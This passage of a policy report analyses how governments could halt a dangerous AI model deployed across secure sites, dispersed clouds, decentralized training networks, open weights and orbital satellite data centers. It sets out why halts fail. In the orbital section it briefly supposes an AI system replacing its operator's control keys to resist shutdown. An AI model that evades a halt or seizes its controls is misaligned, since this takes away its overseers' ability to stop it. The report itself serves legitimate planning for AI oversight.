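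The same precautions could also obstruct the developer's own government. A site secure enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency would have fewer employees to recruit as informants, and its security staff would probably catch an agent posing as a cleaner. It might also accept no commands from outside. Whether the extra security helps or hinders a halt depends on who has access. Officials can stop a model that exists nowhere else if the developer cooperates, or if they already have a right of entry and someone inside who can carry out the order. Otherwise, the site's defenses against thieves, bombs and power cuts may also prevent officials from stopping the model.

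## Deployments spread over many sites and countries

Closing one data center stops a model only if the model isn't running anywhere else. Companies run popular models in many data centers at once, and some now also train a single model across several sites. A dispersed system can still be easy to stop if one company controls all the machines, but it is much harder to stop if the machines have many owners who each hold a full copy of the model.

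### Three forms of dispersal

The most common type of dispersed deployment is one model served from many cloud regions, each of which is a group of data centers in one area. Each region holds complete copies of the model, and software sends every request to a site with spare capacity. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their cloud services. Developers rarely publish a list of the sites that run a model, so officials would have to get that list from the companies.

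A developer can also join several campuses to train one model. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometers apart, each with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager at the company described them as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings.

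Developers spread deployments over many sites mainly because a single site cannot always get enough electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, describes the largest clusters as outgrowing individual data centers for this reason. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The network would need 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber and cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer one large campus wherever they could get the power. Meta, for example, trained its recent Muse models on a single gigawatt-scale cluster, according to Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) in *Inside Prometheus*.

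The third form is a network of small machines with many owners, connected by the ordinary internet. BigScience's *Petals* software lets volunteers run a published model together, with each computer holding part of it. The network produces up to six tokens (word fragments) a second from a model with 70 billion parameters (weights). That is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for an agent working on long tasks. Other networks train new models, which is harder because the machines must exchange much more data.

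### Training with infrequent synchronization

In ordinary training, every chip works on a different batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then average their results, update the weights and start the next batch. They exchange so much data at every step that they need very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that training a model with 671 billion parameters in this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

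Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange data far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method with four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared weights and begin again.

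In its simplest form, the update is:

new shared weights = old shared weights + average of (each site's weights − old shared weights)

DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the changes from earlier rounds. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips exchanged data once every 500 steps, rather than at every step as in ordinary training. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained the ordinary way with the same amount of compute. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters, and later tests were less favorable. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

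Infrequent synchronization also changes what officials would have to do to stop a training run. In ordinary training, one missing machine holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If several campuses trained a model in the ordinary way, closing any one of them would stop the run until the operator restarted it elsewhere from a saved copy.

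Newer methods let training continue when some of the hardware fails. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests, training continued after whole groups of chips failed, and the groups rejoined once they were working again. In simulations with frequent hardware failures, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training, compared with 27 percent for an ordinary method. Google's engineers wanted to protect training from broken chips, but the same design would also let it continue if an official closed one campus, so officials would have to stop every site to end such a run.

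### How large the internet runs are

Training runs over the ordinary internet are still tiny compared with those of the leading developers. A common estimate is that a run needs six operations per parameter for every token of training text. The table applies this estimate to four recent runs and adds Grok 4, the largest known run when Epoch AI made its comparison in 2025.

| Model | Reported | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10²² operations) |
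|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.07 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 |
| Grok 4, for comparison | 2025 | not public | not public | about 50,000 |

Training the Covenant-72B model took about a thousandth as much compute as training Grok 4. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that an average of 17 participants, and never more than 20, contributed to each round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange compressed updates. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have drawn 160 to 320 kilowatts, so the network could have fitted into one small building.

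The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that users would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Orion-100B had more parameters but was only a demonstration. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that its developers stopped it after two days to save money. Its 48 chips were all in American data centers.

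In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that the networks could gather enough chips to do so this decade. The 2026 runs in the table support that doubt, because the two after Covenant-72B were smaller. If the leading developers have kept up their fivefold growth since Grok 4, their largest runs now use about 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

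An official who wants to stop the training of a leading model can therefore still focus on a few large companies. That approach is less likely to stop a finished model, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

### Why the slowest site matters most

Time to halt ends when the last targeted chip stops, so the slowest site determines it. Suppose officials order 20 sites to stop a model within an hour, and each site has a 95 percent chance of meeting the deadline, independently of the others. The chance that all of them meet it is:

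0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, 19 of the 20 sites would stop in time. But almost two times out of three, at least one site would still be running the model after an hour. For a 95 percent chance of stopping all 20, each site would have to be 99.7 percent reliable.

The expected time to shut down every site also grows with the number of sites. Suppose the sites take an hour on average to comply, with most finishing sooner and a few taking much longer. If these times follow an exponential distribution, a standard model of waiting times, the slowest of the 20 will take 3.6 hours on average.

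Failures at real sites are linked, because data centers that belong to one company share control software, engineers and lawyers, and data centers in one country answer to the same courts. If all 20 sites always succeeded or failed together, the chance of a complete halt would rise to 95 percent, but in the other 5 percent of cases none of the sites would stop. If the sites were split evenly among four countries, and those in each country succeeded or failed together, the chance of a complete halt would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. A planner should therefore count the people and systems that could independently fail to carry out an order, rather than the buildings.

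The 95 percent figure is also too high for some sites. If a government protects an operator, the chance that the operator's sites will stop may be close to zero. The chance of a complete halt would then be just as low, however reliably the other sites shut down.

### One operator or many

Spreading a deployment over many sites does little to prevent a shutdown if one operator controls them all and is willing to shut it down. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a private network that connects the company's large AI data centers and lets it move work among them. An operator with such a system can withdraw a model from all its sites without sending anyone there. In June 2026 the US government sent its directive to one company and did not have to locate any data centers.

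The same software would make it hard for officials to shut down the model by closing sites one at a time without the operator's help. When one site goes offline, the software sends that site's users to the others. If officials closed 19 of 20 sites, the service might slow down, but the model would still be running at the last one. Some of the sites may also be in countries where the officials have no legal power over the operator. If the central control system failed or an intruder took it over, the operator might be unable to stop any of its sites remotely.

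Even networks that anyone can join have relied on a few central services. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a program called a validator chose which updates to use. In Pluralis-8B, one program admitted every new machine. The network kept running through 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days, so officials would have achieved little by removing individual machines. Closing the admission program would probably have shrunk the network as members left. Its organizers could have set up a replacement, but officials would have known whom to contact.

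How a network divides the model also affects how hard it is to shut down. Each participant in Covenant-72B held a full copy, so any of them could have continued the training alone, though much more slowly. Pluralis-8B was split into seven parts, and each contributor's machine held only one. If every machine with a particular part had stopped, the rest could not have run the model. However, Pluralis Research, which organized the run, saved copies on its own services, and officials would have had to secure those as well.

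Some projects have no joint training run to interrupt. In Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I*, participants competed for 70 days in the summer of 2026 to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. Each started from the best version so far, trained it independently and submitted the result. Anyone who had the latest version could have kept training it after the competition closed.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

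China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest thing to a real test of shutting down computers with many owners. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that process transactions and earn new coins in return. In September 2019, China had more than three-quarters of the world's mining capacity, according to Citi Newsroom. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share was already falling when the government ordered a crackdown in June 2021.

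Researchers at Cambridge University estimate each country's share every month. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives their figures for China:

| Month in 2021 | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| June | 34.3% |
| July | 0.0% |
| August | 0.0% |
| September | 22.3% |

China still had about 21 percent of Bitcoin mining in data up to January 2022. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* attributes this share to covert mining.

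The two zeros are almost certainly wrong. Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that the Cambridge data suggest they hid their location until they thought it was safe. But miners did switch off many machines because of the ban. Worldwide mining fell by 38 percent after the crackdown, and hidden locations cannot explain the drop, because anyone can estimate the worldwide total from bitcoin's public records.

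Many of the machines soon started up again in other countries. Between April and August 2021, the American share of worldwide bitcoin mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 percent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 percent, according to Rauchs, in *Geographic shift*. These increases overstate the move, because the worldwide total had shrunk, which raised each remaining country's share. China had stopped much of the mining on its territory within weeks, but worldwide mining recovered in less than a year and had reached a record high by the spring of 2022.

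The main lesson for AI is that a national ban can work quickly but not last. China had legal authority over the sites, strong police and much control over the electricity supply, yet a large part of the industry came back within months. The owners still had their machines and could make money with them, and other countries let them in. A government that halted an AI model only on its own territory could expect some operators to respond the same way.

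Bitcoin mining is a poor guide to AI for other reasons too. Mining computers work almost independently and need very little data, so their owners can set them up wherever electricity is cheap. Large AI clusters need fast networks and elaborate cooling, which take much longer to move. Anyone can mine bitcoin with free software, but an operator needs a copy of a secret model's weights to run it. Owners of AI chips also have less reason to defy an order against a single model, because their chips can run a different one the next day, whereas a bitcoin machine is almost worthless if it cannot mine.

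AI is harder to control because it has no equivalent of the public records that showed the fall in worldwide mining. If officials halted a model whose weights had already spread, they might never learn how many copies were still running.

### Why published weights put a model out of reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can order websites to remove the file, but this doesn't delete the copies people already have. There is no central operator who could be ordered to shut the model down, and no list of the places where it runs.

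The same calculation used for 20 sites shows that a complete halt is nearly impossible once many people have copies of a model. Suppose only 1,000 people had kept a copy, officials knew who they all were, and each had a 99 percent chance of obeying an order to delete it. If they decided independently, the chance that all of them would obey would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Popular models have been downloaded far more than 1,000 times, and one remaining copy can be duplicated any number of times.

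The hardware is also becoming easier to get. NVIDIA (2026) published instructions for running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight DGX Spark machines, which are small desktop computers. Each uses at most about 240 watts, so together they draw roughly as much power as an electric heater. Officials could not find such a setup with satellite images or electricity records, and closing every large data center in the country would not shut it down.

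Officials could still limit the use of a published model by ordering cloud companies not to run it and businesses not to offer it to customers. Most users would then lose access, and anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies would need their own chips. These measures would help against harms that require a lot of computing, such as an attack by thousands of agents at once, especially if governments also limited the size of unmonitored clusters. They would help much less if a single copy could do serious damage, for example by explaining how to make a biological weapon. Officials would have to act before the developer of such a model published its weights.

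## Plans for data centers in orbit

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips, run on solar power and radiate their heat into space. By December 2026 only a few small ones had flown, none big enough for a large deployment. SpaceX intends to launch its first full-size AI satellite in late 2027 and has US approval for up to a million. How many it launches will depend mostly on how cheaply its new rocket, Starship, can carry them.

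### Why companies want computers in space

The main reason to put data centers in orbit is access to electricity. In many parts of the United States, a new data center may wait up to five years for a grid connection, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the technology and its costs. Local opposition had also blocked or delayed more than $98 billion worth of American projects by mid-2025, by one industry count. A satellite operator needs no land, cooling water or grid connection, and one approval can cover thousands of satellites.

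Orbit also protects a model's weights from some kinds of theft, because there are no technicians on site to bribe and nobody can carry out a storage drive. Hackers could still get in through the control center or the ground stations, or tamper with the equipment before launch. As with a well-guarded bunker, this protection would help a halt only if no copies of the weights existed elsewhere, and an operator would probably keep one on the ground.

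### Sunlight and heat

Most satellites in low orbit can spend a third or more of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. Designers can avoid most of this darkness with a dawn-dusk orbit, which passes near the poles and follows the line between day and night. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns the plane of the orbit. At the right altitude and angle, the plane turns about one degree a day, which keeps the orbit on that line as the Earth moves around the sun. At 600 kilometers, a satellite in this orbit has uninterrupted sunlight for most of the year and spends at most about 20 minutes of each circuit in shadow during the rest. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground.

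Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the chips. There is no air or water in space to carry it away, so the satellite pumps liquid from the chips through large flat panels, which give off the heat as infrared radiation. The amount follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

heat radiated per square meter = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 20°C, or 293 kelvins, a panel with an emissivity of 0.92 radiates about 385 watts per square meter from each side, or 770 from both. It also absorbs roughly 140 watts per square meter from the Earth's infrared radiation and stray sunlight, so its net loss is about 630 watts per square meter. Cooling 100 kilowatts of chips therefore takes 100,000 ÷ 630, or about 160 square meters of panel, which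 is considerably smaller than a tennis court.

Hotter panels can be much smaller because the heat they radiate rises with the fourth power of their absolute temperature. At 60°C, panels would need less than 90 square meters to radiate the same 100 kilowatts. But the cooling liquid has to be cooler than the chips, which automatically slow down at about 83 to 85°C. Forethought puts the practical limit for the liquid at perhaps 40 to 60°C.

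Weight is a bigger problem than area. The radiators on the International Space Station, a design from the 1990s, shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 100 kilowatts would take almost eight tons of them. Forethought expects lightweight carbon-fiber panels to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to less than 600 kilograms. NASA has tested similar panels on the ground, but nobody has flown them at the size a data center would need.

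Nobody can repair the satellites, so a failed chip stays out of service, and the solar panels and radiators that served it are partly wasted. The lack of staff also matters for a halt, because nobody could switch off the equipment by hand if the control software failed.

### Separate satellites or one large station

Companies have proposed two main designs. One is a fleet of satellites linked by lasers, each carrying its own chips, solar panels and radiators. SpaceX, Google and Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Jeff Bezos, favor this approach. The startup Starcloud instead plans a station where computing modules of about 40 megawatts each dock to a central spine and draw power from a shared solar array.

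Fleets are easier to build because SpaceX already mass-produces communications satellites. A single 40-megawatt module, by contrast, would need about six hectares of radiators at 20°C, and nobody has assembled anything close to that size in orbit. Weight is also a problem, because a module launched whole on one Starship carrying 150 tons would need to provide about 270 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX is aiming for 70 in its own design, although Starcloud could launch the solar array separately. Forethought considers Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic.

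A station's advantage is that cables can connect all its chips. Commercial laser links between distant satellites carry only about 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far too slow for ordinary training of the largest models. If the chips had to exchange one terabyte of data after each training step of about a second, the exchange would take 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, and the chips would be idle almost all the time. Google proposes flying its satellites a kilometer or less apart, where lasers might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second. The exchange would then take at least four seconds, still longer than the step.

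Training methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange data only once every few hundred steps, weaken this objection. If the satellites exchanged the same terabyte every 500 steps, the delay would add only about 16 percent to the training time. But each satellite would have to hold the whole model along with the extra data that training requires, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Forethought expects orbital data centers to run only inference at first. That seems right for the largest models, though a fleet might be able to train smaller ones.

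A fleet of satellites is much better suited to inference than to training. A satellite with one rack of modern servers can hold a complete copy of a large model and answer requests without help from other satellites. The requests and answers are small, and a signal takes only a few milliseconds to reach the ground from low orbit. Radiation is also less of a problem. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, or at most about seven a year on a satellite with 72 chips. If an error damages the weights during inference, the operator can reload them, whereas an undetected error during training could spread into the saved model.

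A satellite fleet running inference could therefore contain thousands of complete copies of one model. Shutting down some of the satellites would slow the service without ending it, as with cloud regions on the ground.

### What has flown and what is still on paper

The table shows how far the best-known projects had got. The entries for the first four rely on Forethought's account from May 2026.

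| Project | Design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | Docked station | Launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025; the station is only a proposal |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | Fleet | 12 satellites operating; has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model in orbit |
| Project Suncatcher (Google) | Fleet in tight clusters | Announced in November 2025; chips tested for radiation on the ground |
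| Blue Origin | Fleet | Proposed |
| Starmind (SpaceX) | Fleet of up to a million | Authorized in November 2026; no satellites launched |

The Chinese satellites confirmed that a model can run in orbit. In Google's radiation tests, its Trillium chip showed no permanent faults at up to roughly 20 times the dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometers. These results provide little evidence about cost, or about cooling a full rack of servers for years without maintenance.

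More projects may follow soon. EconoTimes reports that the FCC is still reviewing other applications for orbital data centers. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a computing module for use in space, so companies that want to build such satellites will not have to design all the electronics themselves.

### SpaceX's Starmind

Starmind is by far the largest of these plans. TechSpot (2026) describes its first satellite model, AI1, as essentially one rack of AI servers with solar panels, radiators and engines attached. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists a wingspan of 70 meters, a height of 20 meters and an average computing power of 120 kilowatts, with peaks of 150.

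Those figures, from June 2026, are already out of date. In August, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the first satellite would carry an adapted Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, a system with 72 AI chips. It would use 175 kilowatts on average and up to 250 at peak, according to *SpaceX unveils $100B Louisiana spaceport, targets 175 kW NVIDIA AI system* (Buntz, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) confirmed the choice of system but gave no power figure or launch date. About 570 satellites drawing 175 kilowatts each would match the 100-megawatt building in the easy case, and about 840 would match one building at Abilene.

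The cooling looks demanding but possible. *SpaceX AI Constellation*, a forum post that copied the June specifications, lists 110 square meters of radiator. If both sides radiate, the panels would have to run at about 56°C to shed 120 kilowatts, near the top of the range that Forethought considers practical. At the 150-kilowatt peak, they would have to reach about 73°C, so the satellite could probably sustain a peak only briefly unless its chips tolerate hotter liquid. The more powerful version would need about 160 square meters at 56°C, and Buntz mentions reports of 30-meter radiator panels for it. Musk wants chips that can run hotter, and has said that raising the temperature by 20 percent in kelvins would halve the weight of the radiators. This fits the fourth-power law, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. But a 20 percent rise from 20°C would bring the panels to 79°C, almost as hot as today's chips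 can get before they slow down.

SpaceX's schedule has already changed. Its May prospectus for investors gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. In June, the company planned to launch prototypes in early 2027, according to Notebookcheck. By August, Musk's target for the first satellite was the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale" in 2028.

The FCC's deadlines are much looser. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines altogether. Instead, the FCC set four, which CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists:

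- one working satellite by November 2033
- 100,000 by November 2035
- 500,000 by November 2038
- the full million by November 2040

The authorization covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, about a third of the range SpaceX requested, and comes with conditions on radio use and disposal. At 175 kilowatts each, a million satellites would provide 175 gigawatts of computing, and the 100,000 due by 2035 would provide 17.5 gigawatts.

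SpaceX acquired the AI company xAI and now also develops AI models, including Grok. If it ran Grok on Starmind, one company would control the model, the satellites, the rockets that launch them and the Starlink network that carries their traffic. Officials would need to call only one company to shut Grok down, but if it refused, there would be no independent cloud or telecom company that could act. SpaceX says the satellites can take computing modules from any supplier, so they could also host other developers' models.

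### What Forethought's cost model found

Forethought compared the cost of supplying one gigawatt of computing for five years on the ground and in orbit. It assumed that the computers would cost $25.6 billion in either place, so the difference in cost comes from power, cooling, buildings and staff on the ground, and from panels, radiators and launches in orbit. Equipment on the ground can stay in use for 20 years, but Forethought assumed that the satellites would be replaced after five. It also added 38 percent to the cost of launches and equipment other than chips, to allow for chips that fail in orbit.

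| Scenario | Cost over five years, per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume lighter satellites. On these figures, orbit becomes competitive when launch costs fall to about $100 per kilogram. They were about $1,500 per kilogram when Forethought published the study in May 2026. The possible savings are modest, since $35.0 billion is 7 percent less than the cost of a data center on the grid.

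The launch cost depends on how often SpaceX can fly the same rocket. Starship has two parts, a booster that lifts it off the ground and an upper stage that reaches orbit. Forethought divides the cost of building each part by its number of flights, adds the cost of operations, and divides the total by the payload:

cost per kilogram = (booster ÷ its flights + upper stage ÷ its flights + operations) ÷ payload

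Launches would cost SpaceX about $93 per kilogram if a $60 million booster and a $30 million upper stage each fly ten times, operations cost $5 million per launch and the payload is 150 tons. The cost would fall to about $51 if each part flies 25 times and operations become cheaper. It would be about $228 if SpaceX reuses only the booster. SpaceX could charge its competitors much more than its own costs.

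When Forethought wrote, SpaceX had recovered Starship boosters and flown one again, but it had never caught or reused an upper stage. Musk called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". Starship has since made progress, releasing a Starlink V3 satellite by late October (photograph in Boucher 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*) and making another test flight on November 14.

Forethought concluded that orbital data centers probably won't provide a meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030, but could account for much of the new capacity built in the 2030s. It was very unsure about the pace. In its slow scenario, SpaceX doesn't achieve rapid reuse until mid-2030, and about 1,100 launches in 2031 carry 4 gigawatts of capacity into orbit. In its fast scenario, Starship deploys Starlink satellites in 2026, which has now happened, and achieves rapid reuse by 2027, and up to 100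 gigawatts are operating by the end of 2030. That would take about 570,000 AI1 satellites, more than the FCC requires by 2038, so this scenario seems very unlikely.

### Where the skeptics disagree

Musk is far more optimistic. In February 2026 he predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing every year than the total installed on Earth. But before selling shares to the public, SpaceX told investors that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, and doing so also protects them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that SpaceX expects to fail.

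Amazon asked the FCC to reject the plan, arguing that building the constellation would take "centuries", according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026). Amazon is building a rival to Starlink, but its arithmetic is sound. SpaceX launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, and at that rate a million would take 400 years. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. This is a strong argument against a million satellites by 2040, but a factory that built 2,500 AI1 satellites a year could still sustain a fleet of 12,500, which would be a very large data center with a combined power of about 2.2 gigawatts.

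Amazon's objection concerns the full million satellites, while Forethought asks when orbital data centers could compete on price, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Four assumptions account for most of the disagreement between optimists and skeptics.

Reuse of the rocket's upper stage matters most. Without it, launch costs in Forethought's own model are more than twice the level at which orbital data centers break even.

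The weight of the satellites matters almost as much. Forethought's slow scenario implies about 24 kilowatts per ton, if each Starship carries 150 tons. SpaceX claims 70 kilowatts per ton for AI1, a satellite that has never flown. If SpaceX achieves this and other costs stay the same, orbital data centers could break even at a launch cost of roughly $230 to $290 per kilogram, depending on whether the claim refers to average or peak power. The company might then compete with data centers on the ground by reusing only the booster. But at $1,500 per kilogram, launching even these lighter satellites would cost about $21 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice the cost of everything except the computers in a grid-connected data center.

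Radiators could also determine whether orbit is cheaper than the grid. Forethought calculated that radiators no better than the space station's would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, more than canceling orbit's $2.6 billion advantage. At $50 per kilogram, the same radiators would add only $1.7 billion, and orbit would still be cheaper. Disagreements about cooling therefore matter most if launch costs fall only partway.

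The last disagreement is about how much more computing companies can build on the ground. Musk has argued that, outside China, power and cooling now limit AI more than the supply of chips does. If he is right, companies might pay extra for computing in orbit because they could not get it anywhere else. Forethought thinks they can work around the grid with gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, at a higher price. SpaceX's own plans suggest that there is still plenty of room to build on the ground. EconoTimes reports that Musk has said the company could add about 10 gigawatts of computing there in 2027. That is equivalent to about 57,000 AI1 satellites.

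Crowding in orbit could limit the size of the fleet even if the economics are favorable. Forethought estimates that a million satellites would be roughly 50 times the number in orbit today. Each Starlink satellite makes 35 to 40 maneuvers a year to avoid collisions. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second, and the rate would probably rise as the orbits filled up. Starlink has had no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation, which is encouraging, but its fleet is only about a hundredth of that size.

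### How soon a halt in orbit could matter

A dangerous AI deployment could need only a small share of the world's computing power. A hundred AI1 satellites would carry 7,200 chips, enough to run many copies of a model. If SpaceX meets its weight target, the satellites would weigh roughly 250 to 360 tons in total, and two or three Starship launches could lift them.

SpaceX also has a reason to launch satellites before they are profitable. Forethought points out that SpaceX may be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years and could use that time to secure the market, even at an initial loss. A sizable deployment could therefore happen in 2028 even if orbit remains a tiny part of the industry until 2030. If officials don't plan how to stop orbital computing until it is cheap, the first satellites could already be running.

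## Stopping computers in orbit without destroying them

Suppose a company runs a dangerous model on 1,000 satellites that each carry 100 kilowatts of computing equipment. Together they match the 100-megawatt building in the easy case, with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips. If the operator cooperates and can still reach its satellites, it could probably stop nearly all of their computers within minutes of sending the command. If it refuses, or someone has locked it out, officials can cut the satellites off from their users, but the solar panels will keep powering the chips.

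### How a command reaches the chips

Commands start at a control center on the ground. Its software normally signs each one with a secret key so the satellites can reject commands from anyone else. The command goes by cable to a ground station and by radio to a communications satellite. In SpaceX's design this would be a Starlink satellite, and lasers would carry the command from there to the right data center satellite. The data center satellite's flight computer, which steers it and distributes electricity, passes the command to the AI servers, which engineers call the payload.

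The operator can tell the servers to reject new requests and unload the weights, just as it would on the ground. It can also have the flight computer cut the servers' electricity, which works even if an intruder controls the servers, as long as the intruder doesn't control the flight computer too. Forethought suggests that orbital data centers might also power down during a severe solar storm, so a company may have practiced most of a shutdown before any official asks for one.

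If a satellite's lasers fail, the operator has to use radio. SpaceX told the FCC that its radio links would mainly go through its existing ground stations. Because the radio normally stays off, the satellite presumably has to detect the laser failure and switch the radio on by itself. SpaceX also said that the radio might carry a limited amount of other data, such as a model's last answers to users before the company disposes of a satellite. Officials who want to isolate the satellites therefore have to block both the radio and the lasers' route to the ground.

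### How long a willing operator would need

A shutdown command sent by laser can cross half the globe in less than a tenth of a second, plus a short delay at each relay, so distance hardly matters. Without laser links, the operator would have to wait for each satellite to pass over a ground station. A satellite at an altitude of 600 kilometers circles the Earth in about 97 minutes and stays within range of any one station for only about ten minutes.

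The people involved will probably take much longer to act than the signal takes to reach the satellites. The June 2026 order took hours to reach one user of Fable 5, even though no satellites were involved. A satellite operator would also have to identify which satellites held the model and check the command carefully, because a mistake sent to 1,000 identical machines could disable all of them.

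As with many data centers, the halt is complete only when the last machine stops. Even if each satellite independently had a 99.9 percent chance of obeying promptly, the chance that all 1,000 would do so is about 37 percent. On average, one satellite would still be running the model. If only its lasers had failed, the operator could probably reach it by radio within an orbit or two. If its radio had failed as well, nobody could tell it to stop or check whether it had. Such a satellite could not serve any users either, so officials might decide to count the halt as complete without it. They should decide this before giving the order, because under a strict definition the halt would remain incomplete until the satellite broke down or fell to Earth.

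A single large station of the kind Starcloud proposes would have fewer stragglers, because its modules share one power supply and one set of links. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, criticizes this design because one damaged subsystem could disable the whole platform. It favors constellations, which keep working after losing some of their satellites. Officials who want to stop a model would prefer the single station, because it is easier to disable.

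### When the operator refuses or has lost control

If the operator refuses an order, officials can go to the control center with a warrant. If they have the signing keys and engineers who know how to use them, they could send the stop command themselves. No other available measure could switch off the chips. Without the keys and engineers, officials could stop the staff from sending commands, but the satellites would continue whatever they were already doing.

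Officials may also have to seize more than one site. Large operators usually have a backup control center, and if officials missed it, staff there could change the keys and lock the officials out. Starlink's network software runs on computing clusters on the ground, so officials might have to secure several data centers at once.

Seizing the control center achieves little if the operator has already lost control of the satellites. An intruder, or the AI system itself, might have replaced the keys or changed their software. The operator can still cut the servers' power if the flight computers accept its commands. Otherwise, officials can only try to isolate the satellites.

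A government could start by closing ground stations. Police can quickly close those in their own country, since each is at a known address with antennas and cables. However, Starlink has more than a hundred ground stations in the United States and others abroad, and traffic can come down at any that remain open. Customers with Starlink dishes might not need a ground station if SpaceX lets requests pass directly between the dishes and the data center satellites.

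Regulators could also withdraw radio frequencies, but the data center satellites rarely use any, and withdrawing Starlink's would cut off its internet customers too. Ordering Starlink to stop carrying the data center's traffic would do much less harm. That could work well if another company owned the satellites and only rented capacity on Starlink, but if SpaceX owned both and had already defied one order, it might defy this one too.

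Jamming drowns out radio signals with stronger ones. It doesn't require the operator's help, so a government can use it against a foreign company. But radio jammers don't affect lasers, and a jammer on the ground mostly affects nearby dishes and stations. To isolate the whole constellation, a government would have to jam every ground station the operator could use, including those in other countries.

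### What isolated satellites would keep doing

A chatbot on isolated satellites would go idle, as it would in an isolated building, while training runs and some agents continued. The 1,000 satellites could keep working together because they could still exchange data by laser. NSDPI expects training and other work that tolerates delays to move into orbit first, while Forethought expects inference to go first. If NSDPI is right, the satellites would be doing the work that isolation affects least.

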